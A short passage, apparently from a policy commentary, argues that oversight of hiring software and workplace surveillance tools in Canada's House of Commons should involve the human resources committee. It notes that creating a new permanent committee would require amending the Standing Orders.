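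The risk for workers is that hiring software and bossware would be treated only as technology issues. The human resources committee already deals with labour law, and its members are better placed to ask whether the Canada Labour Code should limit automated discipline. The two committees could hold joint hearings. The House would have to change its Standing Orders by majority vote to create the new committee permanently, so the proposal is unlikely to succeed without the government's support.
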